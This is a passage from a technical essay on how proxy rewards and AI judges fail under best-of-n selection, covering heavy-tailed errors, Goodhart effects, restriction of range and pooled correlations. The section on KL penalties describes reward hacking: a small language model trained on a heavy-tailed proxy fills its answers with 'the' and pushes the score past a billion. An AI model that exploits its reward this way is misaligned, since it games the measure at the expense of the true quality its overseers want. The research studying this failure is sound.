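An output with an extreme score is either good with a large error or bad with an even larger one. If half the outputs are correct, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0, a score of 5 requires an error of 4 on a correct output or 5 on a wrong one. Under a standard normal distribution, an error of 4 is 90 times as likely as an error of 5, so the output is almost certainly correct. At a score of 10, the ratio is over 13,000. Under a Laplace distribution of scale 1, the ratio is 2.7 at both scores. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy tails, it is 2.2 at a score of 5 and 1.5 at a score of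 10. Errors of 99 and 100 are about equally likely under this t distribution, so a score of 100 is hardly any evidence that an output is correct.

| Proxy reward | Chance correct, normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 73% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues also show that if the error is independent and its density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, expected quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition. For any independent error that doesn't, there is some distribution of quality for which expected quality falls as the score rises over some range.

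The error distribution also affects how quickly results change with n. With normal errors and right-or-wrong answers, the remaining failure rate shrinks more slowly than any power of n, so removing the last few failures takes a very large number of draws. With Laplace errors, results plateau quickly, and further draws don't help. With Student's t errors, the advantage over a random pick eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails, so the advantage shrinks faster.

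In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had already found the plateau for exponential errors and the return to average for power-law errors, in both cases with quality spread evenly over a fixed range. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further selection is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They also show that the outcome can change when quality has no ceiling. If quality and error both follow power laws and the error's tail is thinner, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top, because exceptional outputs are more common than exceptional errors. If the error's tail is thicker, further selection does harm.

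### Errors that depend on quality

The errors considered so far were no more likely to be large for bad outputs than for good ones. But a learned reward model may score nonsense more erratically than good answers.

Even normal errors can then ruin the top. Under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an error of size x has a log-likelihood of about -x²/(2σ²). Explaining an extreme score s by an output of quality q requires an error of s - q, which costs

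s²/(2σ²) - s × q/σ² + smaller terms.

If σ is the same for all outputs, the first term cancels in any comparison, and the second term favours the better output. If σ is larger for bad outputs, the first term favours them, and because it grows with the square of s, it outweighs any advantage in quality once s is large enough. Gui and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the selected output's quality converges to whichever quality level has the largest σ. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than a random pick.

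Suppose half the outputs are correct, and their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong outputs' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A correct output then outscores a wrong one 71% of the time. But an output with a score of 3 has a 60% chance of being correct, and one with a score of 5 has only a 12% chance. Best-of-n picks a correct output about 64% of the time around n = 5, and about 45% of the time at n = 100.

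Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this set-up as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If the two groups have mean scores μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, with μ_c and σ_w the larger of each pair, their rough estimate of the turning point is

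n* = exp( (μ_c - μ_w)² / (2(σ_w - σ_c)²) ).

For the example above, n* is about 7, close to the actual peak. The formula is very sensitive to the spread of the wrong answers. Reducing their standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.25 raises n* from about 7 to about 3,000. Two proxies with similar histograms can therefore have very different safe limits.

The same analysis shows why a pairwise statistic is a poor predictor of failures at the top. Going from one draw to two raises accuracy whenever a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. Accuracy at large n depends on the upper tails of the score distributions, which the pairwise figure does not determine. Whether accuracy rises or falls at first, it can later do either.

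Some evidence suggests that real reward models have this pattern. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a maths or programming problem and a model that answered it. Correct answers scored higher on average, and wrong answers often had the larger variance in scores, though one of the six reward models was an exception. This fits the account but doesn't establish it, because variance reflects both ends of the distribution. Wrong answers include gibberish as well as near misses, and gibberish with very low scores would raise the variance without ever being selected by best-of-n sampling.

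Equal variance does not guarantee safety either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every quality level, but its tail gets heavier as outputs get worse. As selection tightens, the expected quality of the selected outputs falls without limit.

These failures are examples of the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which outputs with extreme scores differ in kind from the ordinary outputs used to measure the correlation. The regressional form reduces the benefit of selection, while the extremal form can reverse it. Heavy-tailed independent error falls between the two because it raises scores through luck, as in the regressional form, but the reduction in benefit approaches 100% at extreme scores.

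### Simulated proxies with up to 512 draws

Gui and colleagues tested their theory on simulated proxies. They used all 162 combinations of three distributions of quality, nine kinds of error and six correlations between proxy and quality (0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95). For each combination, they generated 20,000 sets of outputs and applied best-of-n with n up to 512. They counted a downturn only if the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

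Their main quality distribution is uniform, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Quality turned down in 24 of its 54 cells: all those with Student's t errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, at every correlation including 0.95. Normal errors never produced a downturn, and quality levelled off with Laplace errors. Student's t errors with 30 degrees of freedom should also send quality back to the average eventually, but all of those curves were still rising at n = 512.

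The authors then ran 12 additional cells with normal errors whose size depended on quality. In six of them the best outputs had the largest errors, and quality was highest at n = 512. In the other six the worst outputs had the largest errors, with a standard deviation about seven times that of the best outputs. Four of these had downturns:

- The peak came at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 for correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.
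- The largest drop was 1.94 standard deviations of quality. Since the best possible output is only 1.73 above average, that proxy must have finished below a random pick.
- At a correlation of 0.8, the drop was 0.60 even though the proxy's rank accuracy, a measure like pairwise accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.828.

At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95 no downturn appeared by n = 512, although the theory predicts one later.

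Large errors at both extremes of quality can cancel out. One of the nine error types in the main grid multiplies quality by a random factor, which gives the best and worst outputs equally large errors. In the cells where quality was evenly spread, the quality of the selected outputs still rose with n, because the better outputs score higher when the errors are the same size. If the worst outputs were further from zero than the best, the same error type would make selection favor the worst outputs.

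Gui and colleagues conclude that the error's tail determines whether quality falls, and correlation determines where. The claim about the tail is correct when errors are independent and quality has a ceiling, but it fails in the additional cells, where normally distributed errors caused downturns. It is also hard to apply, because quality eventually returns to the average even if only one score in a million has a heavy-tailed error. Ordinary tests would not detect errors this rare, and most developers will never draw enough outputs for them to matter.

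For proxies good enough to use, correlation and tail weight together set the location of the peak. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32. At a correlation of 0.95, going from 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom moved it from n = 32 to n = 128, so the tail affects the location at least as much. In an example in the paper's appendix, the peak is near n = 5, 11 or 23 for 1, 3 or 5 degrees of freedom and hardly moves when the noise triples, but the proxies there are very weak, with a correlation below 0.3 for 3 degrees of freedom. Correlation also affects the damage. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the drop shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 as the correlation rose.

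El-Mhamdi and Hoang's more pessimistic rule is that selecting a share smaller than √(1/r² - 1) may be counterproductive when errors are heavy-tailed. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 would allow selecting no less than the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The simulations suggest that the rule is too cautious for best-of-n. At a correlation of 0.95, it sets the limit at the top third, but in the simulations with 2.5 degrees of freedom, quality kept improving up to n = 32, where most winners come from the top 3%.

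### Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

Heavy-tailed errors can also cause harm in reinforcement learning. The KL penalty rests on the assumption that a model close to the original has little opportunity to exploit the proxy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this assumption fails if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. For any target proxy reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some model reaches the target within the limit.

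A model can behave like the original almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output with an enormous score. Suppose one original output in t³ has a proxy reward above t. A model that produces outputs scoring over 10,000 just 0.1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 or more, at a divergence of 0.02 nats from the original, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. Producing scores over a million 0.001% of the time gives the same gain at 0.0003 nats. True quality hardly changes, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true quality than the original model had. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty on divergence instead makes true quality grow without limit, provided quality itself has no ceiling.

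The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may never produce them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase reward and divergence together. To see whether the failure could occur, they trained a small language model on a reward model's score, which they treated as true quality, plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The proxy reward passed a billion and the model filled its answers with "the", although the training adjusted the KL penalty to hold divergence near a target. Clipping the reward to a fixed range would have prevented this. Clipping has a drawback where real outcomes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, because the reward then stays the same however far a gain or loss goes beyond the range.

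Best-of-n is less exposed to this failure because it cannot control how often it produces an extreme output. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of rewards with tails somewhat heavier than exponential, the proxy reward under best-of-n can grow no faster than a power of log n. True quality can still return to the average, as it did in simulations by Kwa and colleagues with n up to 65,536. Quality had twice the standard deviation of the error, so its correlation with the proxy reward was 0.89. True quality rose throughout with normal error, but in five of six combinations with lognormal or Student's t error, it began to decline around n = 100 to 1,000.

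Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens looked normal for the smaller model and were ambiguous for the larger. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score unusually highly. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, and was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They conclude that the rewards are consistent with light tails. This is indirect evidence about the errors because they measured total scores, and 16,000 samples provide little information about outputs rarer than about 1 in 16,000.

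Gao and colleagues repeatedly observed overoptimisation, which light-tailed, independent error should not cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on quality, and that the outputs with the largest errors have features that people dislike. Alternatively, they say, a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models, or the models in Gao's experiments might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

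An example in their paper shows that removing average bias would not be enough to prevent failures at the top. Quality is normally distributed, and the error is zero except for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, where it is large and normally distributed. The proxy is unbiased at every quality level, but only mediocre outputs can reach extreme scores through error. As selection gets stronger, the quality of the selected outputs approaches a limit, which the paper gives as average quality. The correct limit is one standard deviation above average, because among the equally noisy outputs, better ones need less error to reach the same score. Either way, mediocre outputs outscore the best ones, even though the proxy scores the best ones without error.

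In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of one reward model's scores on 1,024 outputs for each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This appears to disagree with the earlier measurement of light tails, but they use the term differently. They first rescale rewards to run from 0 to 1, and they call a tail heavy when many outputs score close to the maximum.

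Under either definition, the distribution of scores alone is not enough to predict whether best-of-n will fail, because replacing heavy-tailed scores with percentiles removes the tail without changing which outputs are picked. For right-or-wrong answers, Gui and colleagues show that the result depends on how often correct outputs reach a given score compared with how often wrong ones do. If this ratio keeps growing at high scores, the accuracy of the selected outputs approaches 100%. If it approaches 1, accuracy returns to the average for unselected outputs, and if it approaches 0, the top-scored outputs are mostly wrong. Estimating the ratio requires someone to check which of the top-scored outputs are correct.

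## Why correlation drops among the top even for a sound proxy

If a developer has people check the top-scored outputs, they will usually find that the proxy ranks these less accurately than it ranks outputs in general. The correlation would drop in this way even if the proxy's errors were normally distributed, independent of quality and harmless, so the drop alone is not evidence of heavy tails or of errors that depend on quality.

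### Restriction of range

Statisticians call the cause "restriction of range", and the standard example is university admissions. If a university admits only applicants with high test scores, those scores will predict its students' grades poorly, even if the test sorted the applicants well. The admitted students have similar scores, while everything else that affects grades varies about as much among them as among all applicants.

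The normal model puts numbers on this. In standard deviations, an output's quality is r times its proxy reward plus a remainder, which has variance 1 - r² and is unrelated to the proxy reward. Keeping only the top-scored outputs reduces the variance of the proxy reward from 1 to some smaller value v, but it changes neither the slope r nor the remainder. The correlation within the group is therefore

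r_top = r√v / √(r²v + 1 - r²).

If the group is the top share p, with a cut-off k standard deviations above the mean, then v = 1 - λ(λ - k). The group's average proxy reward is λ = φ(k)/p, where φ(k) is the height of the standard normal curve at k.

For the top tenth, k is 1.28 and λ is 1.755, so v is 0.17. With r = 0.9, the part of quality that the proxy predicts has a variance of 0.81 × 0.17, or 0.14, down from 0.81 over all outputs. The part it misses still has a variance of 0.19, so the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.65.

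| Group, by proxy reward | Standard deviation of proxy reward | Correlation if r = 0.9 | If r = 0.7 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Top hundredth | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Top thousandth | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Pairwise accuracy falls too. With r = 0.9, the proxy correctly orders 86% of all pairs but only about 66% of pairs within the top 1%.

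Best-of-n depends on the slope, which is 0.9 in every row of that column, so average quality still rose from 2.40 in the top 1% to 3.03 in the top 0.1%, even though the correlation within the top 1% is only 0.54. The correlation falls towards zero as the group narrows, so a rule requiring a minimum correlation among the top-scored outputs would reject every imperfect proxy if the group were small enough.

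The formula is more useful as a baseline. If a proxy has an r of 0.9 overall and 0.6 in its top tenth, restriction of range explains the whole drop. A correlation of 0.2 there would need another explanation, and the labels are the next thing to check.

### Noise in the labels

Human ratings are noisy, and noise lowers the correlation more when outputs are close in quality. If raters' errors are random, the proxy's correlation with their ratings equals its correlation with true quality multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true quality, and it equals the correlation between two independent raters.

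Suppose each output gets one rating, with noise whose standard deviation equals that of true quality over all outputs. Two raters then correlate at 0.50 over all outputs. They correlate at only 0.25 in the top tenth by proxy reward, because the outputs there differ less in quality while the noise stays the same. The measured correlation of a proxy with r = 0.9 falls from 0.64 over all outputs to 0.32 in the top tenth and 0.25 in the top hundredth.

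A second set of ratings can be used to estimate reliability and correct for noise in the ratings. Dividing the measured correlation, 0.32, by the square root of 0.25, the reliability in the top tenth, gives roughly the 0.65 that restriction of range predicts. The reliability has to come from the top tenth because using the reliability across all outputs would correct too little. Averaging 25 ratings per output would also raise the measured correlation in the top tenth to 0.61.

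### A dispute over summarisation metrics

Researchers in automatic summarisation argued over a drop of this kind before reward models were common. Their metrics compare a summary with summaries written by people. ROUGE, the best known, counts shared words and phrases. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that researchers had validated these metrics on summaries from competitions in 2008 and 2009, and that most of those summaries were worse than what later systems produced.

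No human ratings existed for better summaries, so Peyrard measured whether five metrics agreed with each other. For each metric, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates so far, produced summaries ranging from random to nearly the highest possible score. This gave about 1,763 summaries per topic. Peyrard kept those that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric, about 102 per topic. Averaged over the ten pairs of metrics, Kendall's tau was 0.63 on the old competition summaries and -0.06 on the high-scoring ones, where six of the ten pairs had negative correlations. Peyrard concluded that at least some of the metrics must differ widely from human judgment in the high range.

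Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, replied that the comparison had confused high scores with a narrow range of scores. They repeated the analysis with six metrics, using a sample of Peyrard's summaries and a new set of about 419 summaries for each of nearly 11,000 news articles. They averaged the metrics to give each summary one score, cut the range of scores into three equal parts, and computed tau within each part. Averaged over their 15 pairs of metrics, the results were:

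| Range of scores | Competition topics | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Bottom third | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Middle third | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Top third | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Agreement is much lower within each third than over the whole range, as restriction of range predicts. The top third doesn't consistently have the lowest agreement, and on the competition topics it has the highest of the three.

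Bhandari and colleagues also re-examined another of Peyrard's measures. Among the summaries that beat a given summary on at least one metric, it is the share that beat it on every metric. Peyrard had found that this share falls as the given summary gets better, and took this to mean that the metrics disagree more. When Bhandari and colleagues replaced the metrics' scores with random numbers, the share fell in the same way, so the fall is a property of the ratio and doesn't depend on the metrics' scores.

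The reply shows that a drop in correlation from the whole range to the top is not evidence of a special problem at the top, but it does not fully explain Peyrard's numbers. Peyrard had rejected the width of the range as an explanation because the high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the full range, slightly more than the 35% covered by the competition summaries. Bhandari and colleagues used thirds of about that width and found agreement well above zero in all of them.

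Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how Peyrard chose the high-scoring set. A summary qualified by beating the baseline on any one metric, so one that scored low on one metric had to score high on another, which lowers the correlations. For two normally distributed metrics with an overall correlation of 0.9, the correlation is 0.61 among items in the top 5% on one chosen metric, but about 0.4 among items in the top 5% on at least one. Two unrelated metrics would have a correlation of -0.68 in a group chosen the second way. The binning in the reply has a milder form of the same problem, because summaries with the same average score can differ only if a higher score on one metric offsets a lower score on another.

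Neither study had human ratings of good summaries, so neither shows whether any of the metrics tracks human judgment among them. Later work with human ratings again found that correlation depends on how close the scores are. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), metrics correlated weakly or even negatively with human ratings when the summarisation systems being compared had similar scores, and almost perfectly when the scores were far apart.

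### Comparing the best translation systems

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests automatic metrics by how well their scores for competing translation systems match human scores. In 2019, the organisers reported that correlations were typically very high across all systems. When they kept only the four systems with the highest human scores, the correlation fell towards zero or below in seven of 18 language pairs.

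Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested whether the correlation drops among the top systems because their quality is high. If so, the drop should have been sharpest in the four language pairs where the best systems came close to human translators. The correlation fell in two of them, stayed the same in one and rose in the other. It also fell for English to Kazakh, where the best systems were far from human quality. They then held the number of systems fixed and moved a window of four or eight systems from the worst to the best. The correlations varied with no consistent trend. For German to English, the correlation of BLEU, a metric based on shared word sequences, was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and -1 for the top four, although the two groups have three systems in common.

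Swings this large are to be expected with four systems. When two normally distributed measures are unrelated, their correlation across four points is equally likely to take any value between -1 and 1, so a tenth of the time it is above 0.9 or below -0.9. Mathur and colleagues add that the systems in such a group may not differ significantly in human score, in which case the metric's correlation with those scores is due to chance. They conclude that 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few to tell whether metrics get worse as quality rises.

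They also found the reverse of restriction of range, in which one or two very bad systems stretch the range and inflate the correlation. WMT used Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is more sensitive to such outliers than Spearman's rho. For English to German, removing the two systems that were far worse than the other 20 lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source text, fell from 0.92 to -0.01, so almost all of it had come from the gap between those two systems and the rest.

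Removing outliers can also hide the failure that matters most for selection. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system, and its correlation was -0.77. Without that system the correlation was 0.13, which makes YiSi-2 look merely uninformative, though anyone using it to choose a system might well have chosen the poor one. Picking the top group by human score also hides this failure, because it excludes every bad item that the metric overrates. The invented proxy that gives its highest scores to the worst hundredth of outputs would have a perfect correlation within the truly best tenth.

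WMT has since changed its measures. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 round used soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems. This measure gives a metric credit for matching how confidently the human scores separate two systems, so the order of two nearly equal systems counts for little. For single passages, the organisers compared only translations of the same source text, as best-of-n does. GPT-4.1, a language model used as a judge, scored highest on whole systems, with 0.85, but reached only 0.49 on single passages, where YiSi-1, an older metric that uses a reference translation, led with 0.56. The range of quality is wider because the headline results cover the whole field of about 20 systems per language pair and because raters scored only the half of the source texts that the systems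 had translated most differently.

One result from 2025 is hard to attribute to a change in the range of quality. When Lavie and colleagues left out translation systems trained using automatic metrics, the score of COMET-22 rose from 0.71 to 0.77. COMET-22 belongs to a family of metrics that are likely training targets. The scores of GPT-4.1 and of chrF, a simple metric based on shared letter sequences, changed by less than 0.01. A change in the range of quality should have affected all the metrics, so it is more likely that COMET-22 overrated systems trained to score well on metrics like it. The training may still have improved the translations, but by less than COMET-22 indicated.

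WMT (2026) planned to rank that year's metrics by their correlation with ratings from people who see three translations side by side. Direct comparison should reduce the noise that matters most when translations are close in quality.

### A test for harm

A low correlation among the top-scored outputs supports claim (a), but it is not evidence that selection does harm. A quality curve that turns downward would be evidence of harm.

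A reliably negative correlation among the top outputs can be evidence that average quality falls at some point as the proxy reward rises, if the outputs were selected by that reward alone and all answer the same prompt. Under those conditions, if average quality never fell, the correlation could be negative only by chance. The negative correlations in Peyrard's study don't meet the first condition, because the group was selected using five metrics together.

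A developer can measure the curve directly by dividing outputs into slices by proxy percentile, collecting ratings in each slice, and comparing the averages. Random noise in the ratings makes the averages less precise but does not bias them, whereas it always pulls a correlation towards zero. For the earlier proxy with r = 0.9 and one noisy rating per output, 50 ratings from the top hundredth and 50 from the rest of the top tenth would give an expected difference in average quality of 0.91, with a standard error of 0.22, so the rise would be clear. The same 50 ratings from the top hundredth would give a correlation of about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.13, which is barely distinguishable from zero. If the raters share a bias with the proxy, however, their ratings could show a rising curve while true quality fell.

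## Correlation pooled across prompts, and tied scores

Many reported correlations are calculated from the outputs for all prompts pooled together, although best-of-n only compares outputs for the same prompt. A pooled correlation can be high because the proxy gives higher scores to outputs for prompts that get good answers, even if its scores don't identify the best answer to a given prompt.

### Two kinds of agreement in one number

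Any proxy reward can be split into the average for its prompt and the output's deviation from that average, and true quality can be split in the same way. The deviations for each prompt add up to zero, so they are uncorrelated with the prompt averages. If B is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from prompt averages, and B′ the same share for true quality, then

pooled r = r_between × √(B × B′) + r_within × √((1 - B) × (1 - B′)).

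r_between is the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation between the two sets of deviations from those averages. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt can change r_between but not which output best-of-n picks.

In the following example, the proxy orders the four prompts perfectly and has no idea which output is best within any of them.

| Prompt | True quality of four outputs | Proxy rewards, in the same order | Quality of the best-of-4 pick |
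|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 15, 14, 13 | 15, 13, 16, 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 12, 11, 10, 9 | 10, 12, 9, 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 7, 5, 8, 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 3 |

Within each prompt, rho and tau are both zero. Over all 16 outputs, rho is 0.94 and pairwise accuracy is 90%, because 96 of the 120 pairs compare outputs for different prompts and the proxy orders all of those correctly. The proxy's picks have an average quality of 8.5, the same as random picks, while perfect selection would average 10.

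Pooling can also make a good proxy look bad. Training on comparisons between outputs for the same prompt doesn't constrain a reward model's overall score level for that prompt, so a model that ranks every prompt's outputs perfectly may still have a low pooled correlation.

In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) measured both effects in machine translation by comparing 26 metrics with human ratings of English-to-German translations. One metric was a deliberate dummy that reads only the source text. It gives all translations of a passage the same score, so its correlation within passages is zero. Its pooled correlation was still 0.26, because its scores reflected how hard each passage is to translate. That placed it 13th, well above BLEU at 0.15. A real metric, metametrics_qe, came fifth by pooled correlation but 19th by average correlation within passages.

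To show the opposite effect, DiIanni and Deutsch took the human ratings and added a random amount to those for each passage, using the same amount for all its translations. The pooled correlation with the original ratings fell, while the three measures that compare only translations of the same passage did not change. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), WMT traditionally grouped translations by source passage, pooled them in 2021, and reported results both ways in 2022.

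### A judge with a pooled correlation of 0.47

Landesberg measured how much this matters for best-of-n with an AI judge, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and four candidate answers to each. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), two of the answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with different random seeds, one from the same model with a changed system prompt, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The candidates were therefore similar, but they were not four draws from one model.

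GPT-5 scored the quality of each answer from 0 to 100, and the study treated these scores as the truth. It did not use human votes as reference labels, although the prompts came from a site known for them. According to Landesberg and Narayan, the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, which is about 16 times cheaper than GPT-5. In a later paper, Landesberg names GPT-5 as the judge, but GPT-4.1-nano seems more likely because GPT-5 did far better as a judge in a small test in the same paper.

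The judge's pooled correlation with the labels was 0.47, and its within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Best-of-4 picked the top-labelled answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick. It recovered 21.0% of the possible gain (95% confidence interval 18.8% to 23.2%).

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. With these shares, the formula above becomes

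pooled r = 0.77 × r_between + 0.22 × r_within.

The within-prompt part contributes only 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47. If the judge had been useless within prompts but just as good between them as it is now, the pooled correlation would still have been 0.41. If it had ordered the outputs perfectly within every prompt, the correlation would have been 0.63. Going from useless to perfect selection within prompts would therefore raise the pooled correlation by 0.22.

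Under the normal model, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation at every n, which predicts 27% here, not far above the actual 21%. Someone who mistook the pooled correlation for the within-prompt one would have expected 47%, and that mistake would account for most of the shortfall.

The labels probably make the judge look somewhat worse than it was. GPT-5 scored each answer once, at a setting where its scores vary from run to run. This noise lowers the within-prompt correlation. It also makes "perfect selection" partly pick answers that GPT-5 scored too high by chance, which exaggerates the available gain and lowers recovery. A bias that the judge and GPT-5 share would instead make the judge look better.

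The failure in this study is weak selection. The judge's picks were better than random ones, but it agreed poorly with the labels across all the candidates for a prompt, and the pooled correlation hid this. The results don't test claim (a), because they don't isolate the top-scored answers. They also can't show whether quality would fall with more draws, as claim (b) says, since n was always 4.

### When the judge gives the same score

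The judge gave both answers the same score in about 67% of within-prompt pairs. Best-of-n then picks between them at random. If tied pairs differed in quality as much as other pairs, this judge could recover at most about 33% of the possible gain at n = 2, even if it ordered every other pair correctly.

Ties among the top-scored outputs limit the quality of the pick. For example, a judge with only two grades might correctly label the better half of outputs for each prompt "good" and the rest "bad". Once the sample contains a good output, drawing more brings no improvement, so the expected true percentile of the pick approaches 0.75 as n grows. A perfect proxy would reach 0.94 at n = 16. Recovery is 75% at n = 2 and falls towards 50%, but quality never declines.

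With average ranks for ties, this judge has a rho of 0.87, which is higher than its true best-of-2 recovery of 75%. The two are equal only when there are no ties. The usual formula rescales tied ranks to the same spread as untied ones, which raises rho here.

Real judges' scores often cluster near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that answers people had preferred often scored above 8 out of 10, but that two of the judges also gave rejected answers an average of 7 to 8. The paper attributes this to judges seeing answers one at a time, which makes most of them look strong. The amount of clustering varies between judges. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which covers solutions to research-level mathematics problems, two Qwen models gave mostly scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale.

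In Landesberg's data, the crowding of answers at the same score probably matters more than the number of available scores. The judge used about 20 values. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, reducing a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, although five levels lowered it to 40.8%. But the real judge did not spread its answers evenly over its values. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) reanalysed 480 labelled answers from a public sample of the data and found that 61% had a judge score of exactly 0.85 out of 1.

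The judge also tied mostly where selection needed it to choose between answers. Sood compared 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The judge tied on 12 of 14 pairs from two copies of the same model, but on only 2 of 20 pairs in which one answer came from a model told to answer badly. These samples are small, but they suggest that the judge can reject a bad answer but is little help in choosing among decent ones.

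One remedy is to keep more of the information in the judge's output. A judge model assigns a probability to each possible score, and *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that reporting only the most likely score can give the same score to answers with different probabilities. For example, a judge might give two answers each a 60% chance of an 8, with the other 40% on a 9 for the first answer and on a 5 for the second. Both get an 8, but their average scores are 8.4 and 6.8.

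Breaking a tie helps only if the tie-breaker tracks quality. Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 prompts, which cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% but raised the accuracy of the picks by only three percentage points. Adjusting scores for answer length, which also breaks ties, raised average recovery across five judges by 2.6 points but made the judges' verdicts on pairs less accurate.

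### Comparing answers in pairs

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly had a much larger effect at n = 2, raising recovery on the same pairs from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2%. The judge could evidently detect many differences that its separate scores did not reflect.

The gain may extend to best-of-4. When Landesberg combined the available comparisons in the main data, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. However, only 0.02% of the prompts had comparisons for all six pairs of candidates, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory.

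A stricter test had the judge compare all six pairs for every prompt:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

For GPT-4.1-mini, the comparisons also used 2.4 times as many tokens. Landesberg's explanation is that forcing a choice helps only if the judge's comparisons are accurate enough for the task. A tie leads to a random pick, which does no harm on average, whereas a wrong verdict favours the worse answer. With four similar candidates, several of the six comparisons may be close, and errors in them can put the wrong answer first.

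That account is plausible, but besides changing the number of candidates, the stricter test used different judges and far fewer prompts. If recovery varies between prompts as much as in the main study, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 100 prompts and 25 with 40. The test therefore doesn't establish that comparing pairs is worse than scoring answers separately, but it does make a gain as large as the one in best-of-2 unlikely for GPT-4.1-mini.

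### Five judges on the same prompts

Landesberg repeated the main comparison with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

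For every judge, pooled correlation was higher than within-prompt correlation, and recovery was within six percentage points of the within-prompt figure. The normal model's rule worked well here despite the tied scores. GPT-5.2 is closely related to the model that supplied the labels, so part of its lead may reflect similar preferences.

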